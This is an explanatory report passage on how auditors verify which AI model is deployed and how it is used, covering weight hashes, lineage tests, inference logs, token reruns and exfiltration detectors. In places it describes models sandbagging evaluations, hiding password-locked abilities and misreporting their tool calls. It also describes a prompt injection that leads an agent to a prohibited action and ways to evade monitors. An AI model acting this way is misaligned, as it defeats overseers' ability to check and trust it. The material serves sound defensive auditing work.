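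| What the auditor does | Rules it can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes the file | Rule 3: whether two copies are identical | What the model can do |
| Counts the weights | Rule 1: the P in 6 × P × D | How many tokens the developer trained on |
| Runs evaluations | Rule 3; weakly, rule 2 | Abilities that the model did not display |
| Fine-tunes a copy to bring out hidden abilities | Rule 3; weakly, rule 2 | Whether the model had the ability before or has just learned it |
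| Examines the values that the model computes on the way to an answer | Weakly, rules 2 and 3 | What most of those values mean |

If the example model had 300 billion weights instead of the declared 200 billion, the estimate for rule 1 would rise to 1.8×10^25 operations, or 90% of the cap. The number of tokens still has to come from the transcript, because the length of training doesn't affect the size of the file.

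Fine-tuning may test rule 2 better than questions do. If a model that had supposedly never seen the banned texts became an expert on them after far less fine-tuning than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, the auditor should re-examine the model's training data. The result would not prove that the model had seen the texts, because a model with 200 billion weights may learn faster than the much smaller ones in that study.

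### What evaluations miss

Evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Harack and colleagues note that users often keep discovering abilities for months after a model's release. Scher and Thiergart add that evaluators may lack time or access, that someone may later find a better way to draw out an ability, and that developers, or the models themselves, may deliberately lower performance on the evaluations.

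Rare behaviour is easy to miss even when nobody is hiding it. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, an evaluation with 10,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of triggering it. The example developer handles about 200 million exchanges a day, so its users would encounter the behaviour about 200 times a day.

Fine-tuning usually strengthens an ability that the model already shows faintly. Harack and colleagues warn that if the developer has locked the ability behind a password, there may be nothing to strengthen. Examining the model's internal activity might help, but they consider this an open research problem and think it may fail until researchers better understand how models work. As a precaution, they suggest capping the size of models somewhat below the smallest size that experts believe could be dangerous.

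The developer should not see the test questions in advance. Otherwise, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, it could train the model to do badly on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. But secret questions worry the developer, especially if it is a state. Harack and colleagues give the example of an auditor who learns of a weakness in a military model by testing whether it recognises a particular camouflage pattern. They suggest that neutral states could review the questions.

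### Why a hash is brittle

An evaluation result applies to one set of weights, and a hash identifies that set exactly. However, developers change their models frequently, often for good reasons. Quantization rounds each weight to a shorter format to save memory. At 4 bits per weight, the example's file shrinks from 400 gigabytes to about 100, and its hash is completely different. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, and merging combines the weights of two or more models. Developers can also reorder a model's internal units, which changes the file but not what the model computes.

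The opposite problem, in which a model's behavior changes while its hash stays the same, is more dangerous. A developer can train an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, without changing the original ones. If the developer loads the adapter from a separate file, the original file still matches its registered hash. It also still matches if the developer adds hidden instructions to every prompt. The auditor therefore needs hashes of everything that shapes the answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for public agencies that hashes the weights, the prompt template, the scoring rules and the software.

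### Does one model derive from another?

When the hashes differ, the auditor can test whether the two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the random starting weights. Models that start from different random weights develop their internal units in unrelated orders, even if they train on the same data, but fine-tuning a model keeps its units in the same order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, the models almost certainly share an ancestor.

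A comparison of the weights of 21 models of the same design found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, even though one of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens since it split from its parent. It did not wrongly flag two models as related when they differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data.

For unrelated models, the test result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An auditor who flags every result below 0.01 will wrongly flag one unrelated pair in 100. But the related pairs gave results below 10^-300, so the auditor can set a far stricter limit and still catch them. Reordering the units defeats this version of the test. A second version compares two parts of each layer that a developer would have to reorder in the same way, and it still recognised a related model after the researchers retrained any one of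 its 32 layers from scratch.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, built a test that reordering does not affect. It separated fine-tuned, pruned (with some weights removed) and quantized copies from unrelated models without error, though the models had only about 30 million weights. The test detects shared ancestry but not which model came first, so the auditor needs dated records to establish the order.

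The *modelDNA* tool (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reads only samples of the weights, 100 to 300 megabytes for a typical 15-gigabyte model. It can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. When three models were merged in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true figures. However, the auditor has to supply a list of possible parents, and the estimates mean little if the real parents are not on it.

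Other tests need only a model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether the two models give unusually similar answers to a large set of prompts.

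| Test | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues | Both sets of weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both sets of weights, from models of the same shape | Separated 21 related pairs from 24 unrelated ones without error |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | Named the right parent for 13 of 13 models; no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |
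| *Stemma* | The suspect's answers, and the original's token probabilities | Found 87.8% of related pairs, with 1% false positives |
| *Model Provenance Testing* | Answers to 3,000 prompts | Found 80–90% of related pairs; 90–95% of its matches were correct |

The perfect scores come from small samples. With no false matches in 107 pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. Even at a rate of 1%, a regulator who compared one model with 1,000 unrelated models in a register would get about ten false matches. Results also depend on what the developer did to the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that a simple comparison of weights, similar to one that *modelDNA* uses, almost completely failed to recognise pruned models.

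Lineage tests can help with rule 1 by exposing a developer that passed off an older model's weights as random starting weights. They don't detect distillation, because the new model reuses none of the old one's weights.

### Linking the evaluated model to the one in use

Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a model's hash at the end of training, at evaluation and at deployment. The auditor can tie the first hash to the training transcript by rerunning the final segment of training. At deployment, a machine with confidential computing can hash the model it loads and sign the result. The auditor then checks the signed hash against a list of approved hashes. The design for grant evaluation keeps this list in a public log so that nobody can change it unnoticed. *KNOX* (2026) also ties each answer to the hash of the weights that produced it.

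The list of approved hashes can be part of a model registry. Harack and colleagues propose that the registry record each model's fingerprint, its maker, its evaluations and their results, and the total computation used to create it, including the computation used for any earlier models it builds on.

In case someone extracts the signing keys from the chips, Harack and colleagues propose a timed challenge:

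1. The auditor generates a random question just before sending it, so the developer cannot prepare the answer.
2. The chip has about 50 milliseconds to reply with a calculation that requires the declared weights.
3. A neutral data centre later checks the answer against its own copy of the weights.

A chip running a different model would need seconds or longer to load the declared one, so it could not answer in time. The auditor would challenge all the declared chips at once, so that one could not answer for another. The calculation has to be hard to shortcut but light enough not to disturb the service, and nobody had designed a suitable one when Harack and colleagues made the proposal in 2025.

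Challenges show what is in memory at one moment. A proposed ledger would provide a continuous history by having each chip record the fingerprint of every model it loads, with the time. It is unclear whether anything beyond the chip's own key could protect such a ledger. Very frequent challenges from a neutral system might serve the same purpose and be harder to evade.

On May 17, 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop on verifying AI development, organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. A company has its own reason to want such proof, which would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to a specific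 set of weights.

The summary also lists limits of confidential computing, which requires trust in the chip maker and gives little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. Current versions are generally unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, though the example's 400 gigabytes are well below that. Signed statements may be enough for a company under domestic rules. The organisers think they probably are not enough against a state that controls the data centre, and would add measurements from outside the chips, such as power use.

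### When the auditor has only an interface

A customer, or a regulator without access to the machines, may only be able to send prompts and read the answers. Even this can expose crude substitutions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 models offered by unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Some requests for GPT-5 produced answers typical of cheaper Chinese models.

Quantized versions are much harder to recognise. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of original models from that of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking the models about their own size or precision gave the right answer less than 5% of the time.

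An auditor who has a reference copy of the model can run a more sensitive test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the service and 100 times to the reference copy. They score every answer by how predictable its words are under the reference model, then rank the service's answer to each prompt among the reference copy's 100 answers. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from top to bottom.

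They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time and varied the share of requests that went to the wrong model. Averaged over all shares, the test detected 4-bit versions 39–64% of the time but 8-bit versions only 5–13%, sometimes no more often than it would flag the right model. It detected hidden instructions meant to override a model's safety training 86–90% of the time, though these would not change a hash of the weights. It also detected fine-tuning on as few as 500 examples.

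A provider can try to evade such tests by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Testing with ordinary prompts makes this harder, but Zhu, Ye and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

Some services also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x", asked for one token in return, and compared the average probabilities with earlier ones. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though it was less reliable at detecting changes made with adapters. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. The researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 likely changes.

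A change detected by this method could come from new weights, software or chips, so it is a reason to ask questions, not evidence of a violation. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large platform returned the probabilities. An agreement could require the developer to give them to the auditor.

### Finding every model and every copy

All of these checks start with a model the auditor knows about. The example's training run also leaves 500 checkpoints, each a working model. Those from the last few days of training are probably almost as capable as the final version, and nobody has evaluated them. The developer can easily register all 500, because the transcript already lists them and their hashes take up only 16 kilobytes. The developer can also register every later variant with the hash of its parent, so that the auditor can trace each one back to the model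 it came from.

Models that only the developer's own staff use are harder to find, because no outsider can send them prompts. Scher and Thiergart suggest interviews, whistleblower protection and, between states, ordinary intelligence work. If a country's companies or armed forces were clearly using something more capable than the model under evaluation, the auditor would know another model existed. But Scher and Thiergart think two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may show few outward signs. Rule 3 covers models that the developer serves, and the parties would have to decide whether that includes serving its own employees.

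Copied weights can be used without appearing in the ledger. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move the 100-gigabyte quantized file in 80 seconds, and the file would fit on a memory stick. If someone runs the copy on undeclared chips, the ledger's entries are still true but no longer cover every use of the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no ledger can cover every use of it.

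Scher and Thiergart therefore consider the most promising option to be keeping the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, with security that holds even against the developer. Limiting how much data can leave would give only limited protection, because normal service already sends out so much. If half of the example's 200 billion daily tokens are answers, at about four bytes each, 400 gigabytes leave the data centre every day, as much as four copies of the quantized model. Another option is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, although those chips would have to resist attack. More speculatively, one layer of the model could run only in a monitored centre, so that copies of the other layers would be useless on their own.

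### A quantized model under rule 3

If the example developer registers its 400-gigabyte model but serves the 4-bit version, the hashes will not match. The auditor then has to find out whether the developer changed the model in any way other than rounding its weights.

A lineage test, which checks whether one model derives from another, cannot show that the audited model is the one in use. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of a model with its parent and measured a similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model. But they warn that a light fine-tune can score the same as a 4-bit copy, so a developer could fine-tune the model on 20 million banned tokens, quantize it, and still pass the test.

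The auditor can instead repeat the conversion:

1. The developer registers the hash of the original, along with the conversion program and its settings.
2. The auditor runs the program on the original in a secure facility and hashes the result.
3. The auditor evaluates this quantized version, and the registry ties the results to its hash.
4. Each machine that serves users signs a statement of the weights, adapters, instructions and software it has loaded, and the auditor compares it with the registry.

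If the developer had altered the weights before quantizing them, the hashes in steps 2 and 4 would almost certainly differ. Some quantization methods use sample texts to decide how to round, so the developer would also have to register those texts and any random seed. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme that covers most of these steps. Protected hardware quantizes the model, runs the evaluation and signs the result together with the model's hash. When a user later sends a prompt, the hardware checks the hash again and runs the model only if it matches.

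The evaluation in step 3 has to use the quantized version, because rounding can change how a model behaves. An auditor who tests the service through its interface should also use the quantized version as the reference copy, because comparing the service with the original would often flag an honest developer.

Each update to the model would require another evaluation. If the developer released a new version every month and each evaluation took three weeks, the auditor would be evaluating most of the time. The parties could agree on a short test for a new conversion of the same weights and keep the full evaluation for versions with new training.

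## What can inference plans and logs show about how a model is used?

A developer can serve the model it registered and still break an agreement by letting people use that model in ways the agreement prohibits. An auditor checks for this by comparing the inference plan, which the developer declares beforehand, with the inference logs recorded afterwards.

Harack and colleagues expect rules on use to be harder to verify than rules on training. Developers run models on many kinds of equipment and for many purposes, and usage logs contain far more private information than training records. Most methods of proving that an answer is genuine are much slower than producing the answer. If a few exchanges could help someone build a biological weapon, the auditor may have to examine a large share of the traffic.

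### The inference plan

A complete plan holds everything that someone would need to run the model in the same way and get the same answers. The example developer's plan might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the registered 4-bit version |
| Hardware | Serial numbers of 5,000 chips and a map of the network that connects them |
| Software | Hashes of the serving program, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the tools that the model can call, and the filters that screen inputs and outputs |
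| Permitted uses | Any topic that is not on a list of prohibited ones, in ten named languages |
| Limits | At most 50,000 tokens of reasoning per request; at most 2 million tokens a day for a public account |
| Users | The public, business customers, the developer's own staff and approved security researchers, each with separate limits |

The limit on reasoning restricts the model's capabilities as well as its running cost, because many models give better answers when they reason for longer. The language clause is included because a model's safeguards are often weaker in languages that are rare in its training data.

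The plan has to cover the software as well as a hash of the weights, because the weights alone do not determine a model's behaviour. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a way to prove sampled parts of a model's computation, proposes that a registry cover the model's full configuration, the steps that prepare the input and the rules for choosing each token.

An auditor can review the inference plan before service begins, in a confidential facility if the system prompt or the code is secret. The chips could stay locked until the auditor approves the plan, as with a training plan. Enforcing the plan in hardware would probably require a device that oversees a whole group of chips, since each chip runs only part of a large model and may not hold enough information to identify the model.

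### Which clauses can a program check?

Harack and colleagues want plans to be precise enough to serve as a checklist for automatic tests. The daily limit on public accounts is easy to turn into one:

```
for each public account in today's log:
    total = input tokens + output tokens
    if total > 2,000,000:
        report the account
```

Running the program requires no judgement, so two auditors who run it on the same log will get the same result. But because it counts by account rather than by person, someone with ten accounts could use 20 million tokens a day. The limit is therefore only as effective as the developer's checks on who its users are.

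Checking the clause on the model and software is just as simple to automate. For each log entry, a program compares the hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters with those in the plan, and flags any mismatch. But a dishonest developer could write the right hash next to an answer from the wrong model, so the auditor also has to rerun a sample of the entries.

Suppose the plan allows the model to search software for security flaws only to help fix them. A security company and a criminal could send the same prompt and receive exactly the same answer, so no test of the log entry alone can distinguish the permitted use from the violation. Harack and colleagues use this example to show that the same inference can be compliant in one context and a violation in another.

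The parties could replace the clause with one that allows only accounts on a register of approved security companies to ask for such searches, which a program can check. The new clause would still allow searches by an approved company that misuses the answers, and it would block an honest programmer who is not on the register.

A ban on certain topics falls in between. The evidence is in the text, but a program has to interpret the text to find it and will make mistakes.

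### What a log entry needs

A bare transcript of prompts and answers would be enough for a reader, but an auditor needs more from an inference log:

| Field | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Entry number, time and hash of the previous entry | Detecting altered or deleted entries |
| Account and user category | Applying the right limits |
| Hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software | Comparing the entry with the plan and the registry |
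| Input and output tokens, including any reasoning hidden from the user | Rerunning the exchange, counting tokens and screening topics |
| Random seed and sampling settings | Working out which tokens the model should have produced |
| Chip model, parallel layout and batch size | Repeating the computation exactly |
| Filter results | Finding out whether a filter ran and what it decided |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype log that chains its entries together by hash, as a developer can do with amendments to a training plan. To check the log, the auditor's program recalculates the hashes from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

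A chain is poorly suited to spot checks, because verifying an entry in the middle means working through the chain. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents were authorised to do, therefore adds Merkle trees. It chains the individual records, then periodically timestamps and seals a Merkle root covering a whole batch.

### Tool calls and messages between agents

A chatbot's log is mostly text. An agent also searches the web, edits files, runs programs and sends messages, often for hours. Its log has to include these actions, because an answer that looks compliant may follow an action that broke the rules.

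*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the points where information enters or leaves an agent's working state, such as when the agent's software shortens the conversation to save space or restores an earlier version of the work.

| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a web page or file | The source, a hash of the content and the tool that fetched it |
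| The software shortens the conversation | Which of the user's restrictions it kept or dropped, and a hash of the full version |
| The agent takes an action | The tool, its inputs, the approval, the time and the number of times the action ran |
| The software restores an earlier state | Which saved versions of the files, conversation and memory it restored, and which effects it could not undo |

The same work gives an example in which an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The page is long, so the software shortens the conversation and drops one of the user's restrictions. Text from the page ends up in the agent's long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves that text and takes a prohibited action. An auditor who saw only that session would find the violation but not its cause, and might blame the wrong user.

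Such records take little time to create and little space to store. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a chained action log that added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If the example's 200 million daily exchanges led to 400 million tool calls, the log would grow by about 205 gigabytes a day.

A model's report of its own actions can also be wrong. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call, with hashes of the input and output. Comparing the receipts with the model's report shows whether the report includes searches that never happened or omits ones that did. The receipts don't protect against a dishonest developer, who controls the software that signs them.

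Logs of messages between agents raise a similar problem. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log still depends on trust in its operator. If the agents belong to different companies, each company can log the messages it sent and received, and an auditor can compare the two logs. This check is unavailable when a developer's agents talk only to one another, because no other company has a log of the messages.

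The developer's own staff may be the heaviest users of its agents. If the developer logs use only at the gateway for customers, the log won't include employees who connect directly to the servers. An agreement that covers internal use should therefore require logging at the servers. It should also require a separate section for internal work in the plan, since researchers may have good reasons to run a model without its usual filters.

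### Did the action happen?

Suppose an agent tries to email a customer list to an outside address, and a filter decides to block it. A log entry that reads "blocked" could mean that the filter made a decision, that the mail program received the instruction, or that no email left. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a format that keeps these apart by using four kinds of record:

- **Decision:** what the filter or other control decided, such as to release, redact or block something, and on what basis.
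- **Control:** whether the instruction was sent and whether the receiving program reported getting it.
- **Execution:** whether the program reports that it carried out the action, failed or suppressed it.
- **Effect:** what someone observed afterwards, and whether the observer was independent of the program that acted.

Each record has a hash and may have a signature. The records also contain hashes of the action the control authorised and the action the program ran, so an auditor can detect a substitution between approval and execution. A missing record is never counted as a pass.

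According to Abak, a signed report can still be false, and an independent witness can confirm only that nobody has removed records from the end of a chain since the witness last saw it. The format was still experimental in September 2026. Its main use for an auditor would be to prevent a log of decisions from being mistaken for a log of outcomes.

### Rerunning a sampled exchange

An auditor can check whether the declared model produced a logged answer by running the model again. The rerun can reproduce the logged answer exactly if the log contains all the conditions of the original run. Otherwise, the auditor has to allow for rounding differences.

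To generate each token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. Many serving programs then add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can regenerate them and work out which token the program should have picked.

Say the word "river" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.3, while "stream" has 4.2 and 1.6. The totals are 5.3 and 5.8, so the program should pick "stream". *DiFR* turns this into a measure of how far a logged token, t, is from the expected one:

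gap = highest total − total for t

The gap is 0 if the log contains "stream" and 0.5 if it contains "river". Rounding can swap the order of two tokens whose totals are almost equal, so accurate logs contain some small gaps, but large gaps are harder to explain.

The whole check goes like this:

1. After the developer has committed to its log, the auditor picks entries at random and the developer reveals them.
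2. The auditor feeds each prompt and its logged answer into the declared model together. One pass gives the scores at every position.
3. The auditor regenerates the random numbers from the seed and calculates the gap for each token of the answer.
4. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a limit measured on trusted machines.

Feeding the finished answer into the model is several times faster than having the model write it again token by token. It also prevents the first mismatch from making the rest of the comparison useless, since a new answer that began with "river" would probably continue differently from one that began with "stream".

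*DiFR* tested this on three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The test separated 4-bit versions from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens were stored using fewer bits.

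For the 30-billion-weight model, the basic test missed the smallest changes when the auditor accepted results from several types of chip. The auditor could catch them by using the same set-up as the developer, or by combining the gaps in a way that gave more weight to rare, large ones.

The developer does no extra work beyond logging the seed. Checking 3,000 of the example's exchanges, at 1,000 tokens each, would take the equivalent of one chip running for 50 minutes at 40% of its peak speed. That sample is easily large enough to detect a developer that always serves the wrong model. If the developer served the wrong model in only 1% of exchanges, the average over the whole sample would barely change, so the auditor would have to judge each exchange separately. An answer of 500 tokens is long enough to reveal a 4-bit version but probably too short to reveal the subtler changes.

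*DiFR* did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. The method also requires access to the weights, so an auditor of a secret model would need that access in a secure facility.

How well an auditor can tell which version of a model was used, without the seed or the weights, depends heavily on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier recognised 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a 70-billion-weight model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with an 8-billion-weight model.

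### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Tokens carry limited information about which model produced them, because a slightly altered model picks the same token most of the time. The values the model computes before picking each token carry more, but storing them all would take too much space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores only the 128 largest values from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. It keeps the largest because rounding affects them less than small ones. A compact encoding reduces each set to 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

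The auditor reruns the exchange and counts how many of the 128 values differ substantially. In honest runs on different chips and with different attention kernels, at most 28 differed. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed. With the limit set at 38, the method made no errors in these tests. It also detected answers produced by a different model or with a less precise number format.

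*DiFR* includes a fingerprint of its own, which combines the internal values into a few random mixtures. It recognised 4-bit versions after only two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than *TOPLOC*. Newer designs aim to reduce the cost further or to make fingerprints harder to fake:

| Method | Cost to the developer | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, tokens only | Logging the seed | Wrong model, number format or sampling settings |
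| *TOPLOC* | 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token | Wrong model, prompt or number format |
| *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) | 224 bytes per request and up to 2.1% more work | A substitute model |
| Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE* | Less than 1% of throughput | A substitute or cheaper model, and overcharging for tokens |

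A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model would compute these values when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. A dishonest developer could produce the text some other way and then run the declared model over it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem with speculative decoding. They also expect small prompt changes and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and light fine-tuning is what worries an auditor under rule 2.

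These methods come from the market for rented AI models, where a provider cheats to save money. A provider that has to run the expensive model anyway has no reason to cheat. A state that wants to use a forbidden model may not care about the expense and could run the declared model alongside it. For a treaty, the token check therefore matters more than the fingerprints, because it tests whether the answers are the ones the declared model would have given.

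### Weights hidden in answers

The token check can also help prevent the theft of a model's weights. An attacker who controls a server can hide the weights in its answers, a piece at a time, through small choices between plausible words that a reader wouldn't notice. An accomplice then collects the answers and decodes them. The thieves could then run the model without logging its use.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes rerunning a random sample of the logged exchanges on a separate, isolated server. That server classifies each token by how likely the declared model was to produce it from the logged seed, and by how highly the model ranked it before any random numbers were applied. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can use only the tokens that pass both checks.

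In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. The example developer sends out 400 gigabytes of answers each day, so at most 2 gigabytes of that could be stolen weights. At that rate, the full 400-gigabyte weights file would take at least 200 days to leak, and the 4-bit version would take at least 50 days.

False alarms are a problem at this scale. Rinberg and colleagues report a false alarm rate below 1% in their abstract and of 0.01% in their introduction. Even at the lower rate, which is per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token. That is nearly 10 million answers a day in the example. Rinberg and colleagues let each security team decide how to combine the flags, because an attacker might spread the data across many users or concentrate it on one machine.

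Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest policy, which is to raise an alarm at the first token in the worst category. Within 250 honest responses, it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of trials. Their own method adds up evidence across whole responses. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

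1 + λ × (A − q)

The variable A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly each response affects the score. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. A suspicious response then multiplies the score by 2.8, and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. If half of the responses are suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 14 responses, and the system raises the alarm. If only one in ten is suspicious, the score tends to shrink.

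The full method keeps seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and adjusts λ as it runs. The chance that it raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software remain similar to those used to estimate q, so a software update may require estimating q again.

The method detected the attack in every trial where the attacker did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses. Attackers who knew the seed could hide their choices among the near-ties where honest mismatches occur. For one model, the method missed an attack that leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking the example's 4-bit model would take almost nine months, even if every answer carried stolen data. Leaking a 32-byte cryptographic key, however, would take only about 17 answers.

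Both designs assume that the log is trustworthy and that only the server is under attack. These assumptions suit a company defending itself against thieves, but an auditor who suspects the company can't make them. A developer wanting to copy its own weights would also have easier ways to do so, unless the agreement confined the weights to a monitored data centre.

### Screening millions of conversations for meaning

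A log entry can pass every rerun and still contain a prohibited conversation. If one exchange in a million broke a topic rule, an auditor would have to read 3 million random entries for a 95% chance of finding one, so models have to do most of the reading.

Anthropic built Clio, described in *Clio* (2024), to find out how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from Clio's output, describes how the system works:

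1. A model summarises aspects of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. The system groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. It removes clusters with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations, and a model describes the rest.
4. Another model grades each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

An auditor could use such a system to compare a model's declared uses with its actual ones. If the plan listed only programming help and customer service, a large cluster about virology would need an explanation. But the auditor could miss forty conversations about a prohibited weapon out of 200 million that day, because step 3 hides small clusters to protect people who use the model in unusual ways.

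To find rare violations, a classifier (a model that assigns text to a category) has to judge every exchange separately. It usually gives each text a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to raise a flag. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set this threshold for three language models so that they would wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless cases. BERT, a small and much older model, then found 99.5% of the cases it should have flagged, compared with 87.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had found 88.7% with a looser threshold, but its scores were too coarse to allow a better balance between missed cases and false flags.

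Suppose the example developer uses a classifier that finds 87.5% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges. If one exchange in a million is a violation, there are 200 violations a day. The classifier catches 175 of them but also flags 2 million harmless exchanges, so only about one flag in 11,400 is correct.

A second classifier with the same error rates could check the flagged exchanges. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 20,000 false alarms and 153 violations would remain. At a minute per exchange, 42 people could review them in an eight-hour day. In practice, two language models are likely to misclassify some of the same texts, so more false alarms would remain. Users who disguise their requests would also lower the detection rate.

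Running a classifier on every exchange takes little compute. A classifier with a billion weights could process all 200 billion daily tokens on about a dozen of the developer's chips. The developer can register the classifier's hash, run the classifier on every exchange and log the results. The auditor then only has to rerun a random sample to confirm that the developer used the registered classifier and recorded its results accurately.

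### What the logs cost to store

At 4 bytes per token, the example's 200 billion daily tokens take up 0.8 terabytes. A year of logs is about 290 terabytes, which would cost about $5,800 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Renting the 5,000 chips in the example plan, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost $240,000 a day.

Adding *TOPLOC* fingerprints for 100 billion answer tokens a day would double the size of the log. Even with these fingerprints and tool calls, a year of records would probably take up less than a petabyte, compared with 1.4 petabytes for the checkpoints from the training run.

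### The privacy objection

The logs would contain a year of people's medical questions, legal problems, business plans and private confessions. Requiring the developer to keep them would create a target for theft, and a government could be tempted to use an audit to read them. If the developer is a state, the logs may include military or intelligence work.

The parties can reduce the danger by limiting who holds the text, and for how long:

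| Arrangement | What the auditor can still do | What the parties give up |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the logs, and the auditor holds only the nightly roots | Sample any day of the past year | A year of conversations remains exposed to theft or misuse |
| The developer deletes logs after 30 days | Sample the past month | Old exchanges are gone when a later discovery makes them important |
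| The auditor picks a sample each night, and the developer deletes the rest | Check the sample for as long as the developer keeps it | Nobody can search for related exchanges after an incident |
| The developer keeps only commitments | Check a copy that a user or whistleblower supplies | The auditor cannot demand any entry |
| Both parties encrypt the logs, so that neither can open them alone | Examine entries that both agree to open | Either party can refuse |

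For a company under domestic rules, the obvious first step is to store logs locally. This keeps the text from the regulator but doesn't protect it from thieves or curious employees. Deleting logs early helps protect against both, and routine sampling can still work as well if the auditor picks entries before they are deleted. However, early deletion would prevent auditors from rechecking old records with better tools.

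Keeping only a nightly sample would protect the most people. If the auditor picked 3,000 exchanges a night, the developer would store 12 megabytes of text a day instead of 0.8 terabytes. Rule 3 forbids this because it requires a year of logs. The parties could relax it for ordinary conversations and keep full logs for the users and topics that worry them most, such as the approved security researchers.

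*Mandato* applies a similar idea within each log entry. It replaces sensitive details with commitments, which keeps the details out of copies of the log but lets the operator reveal them later if necessary. Someone still has to keep the originals for as long as an auditor might ask for them. The remaining fields can also reveal sensitive information. For example, the times and token counts of a military account could show when an operation was under way.

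Users may also ask a developer to delete their conversations. The developer can erase an entry's text and salt but leave its hash in place, so the rest of the Merkle tree can still be verified. But the auditor then cannot tell an honest deletion from the destruction of evidence. An agreement could require the developer to log each deletion request when it arrives and to finish any pending check before deleting the entry. If users normally asked to delete one exchange in a thousand, the auditor would expect about 3 gaps in a sample of 3,000 and would need an explanation for 30.

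## How can an auditor tell that nothing was left out?

The example developer may hand over only genuine records and still have trained a second model that it never mentioned. The auditor cannot ask for the data and checkpoints from that training run without knowing that they exist.

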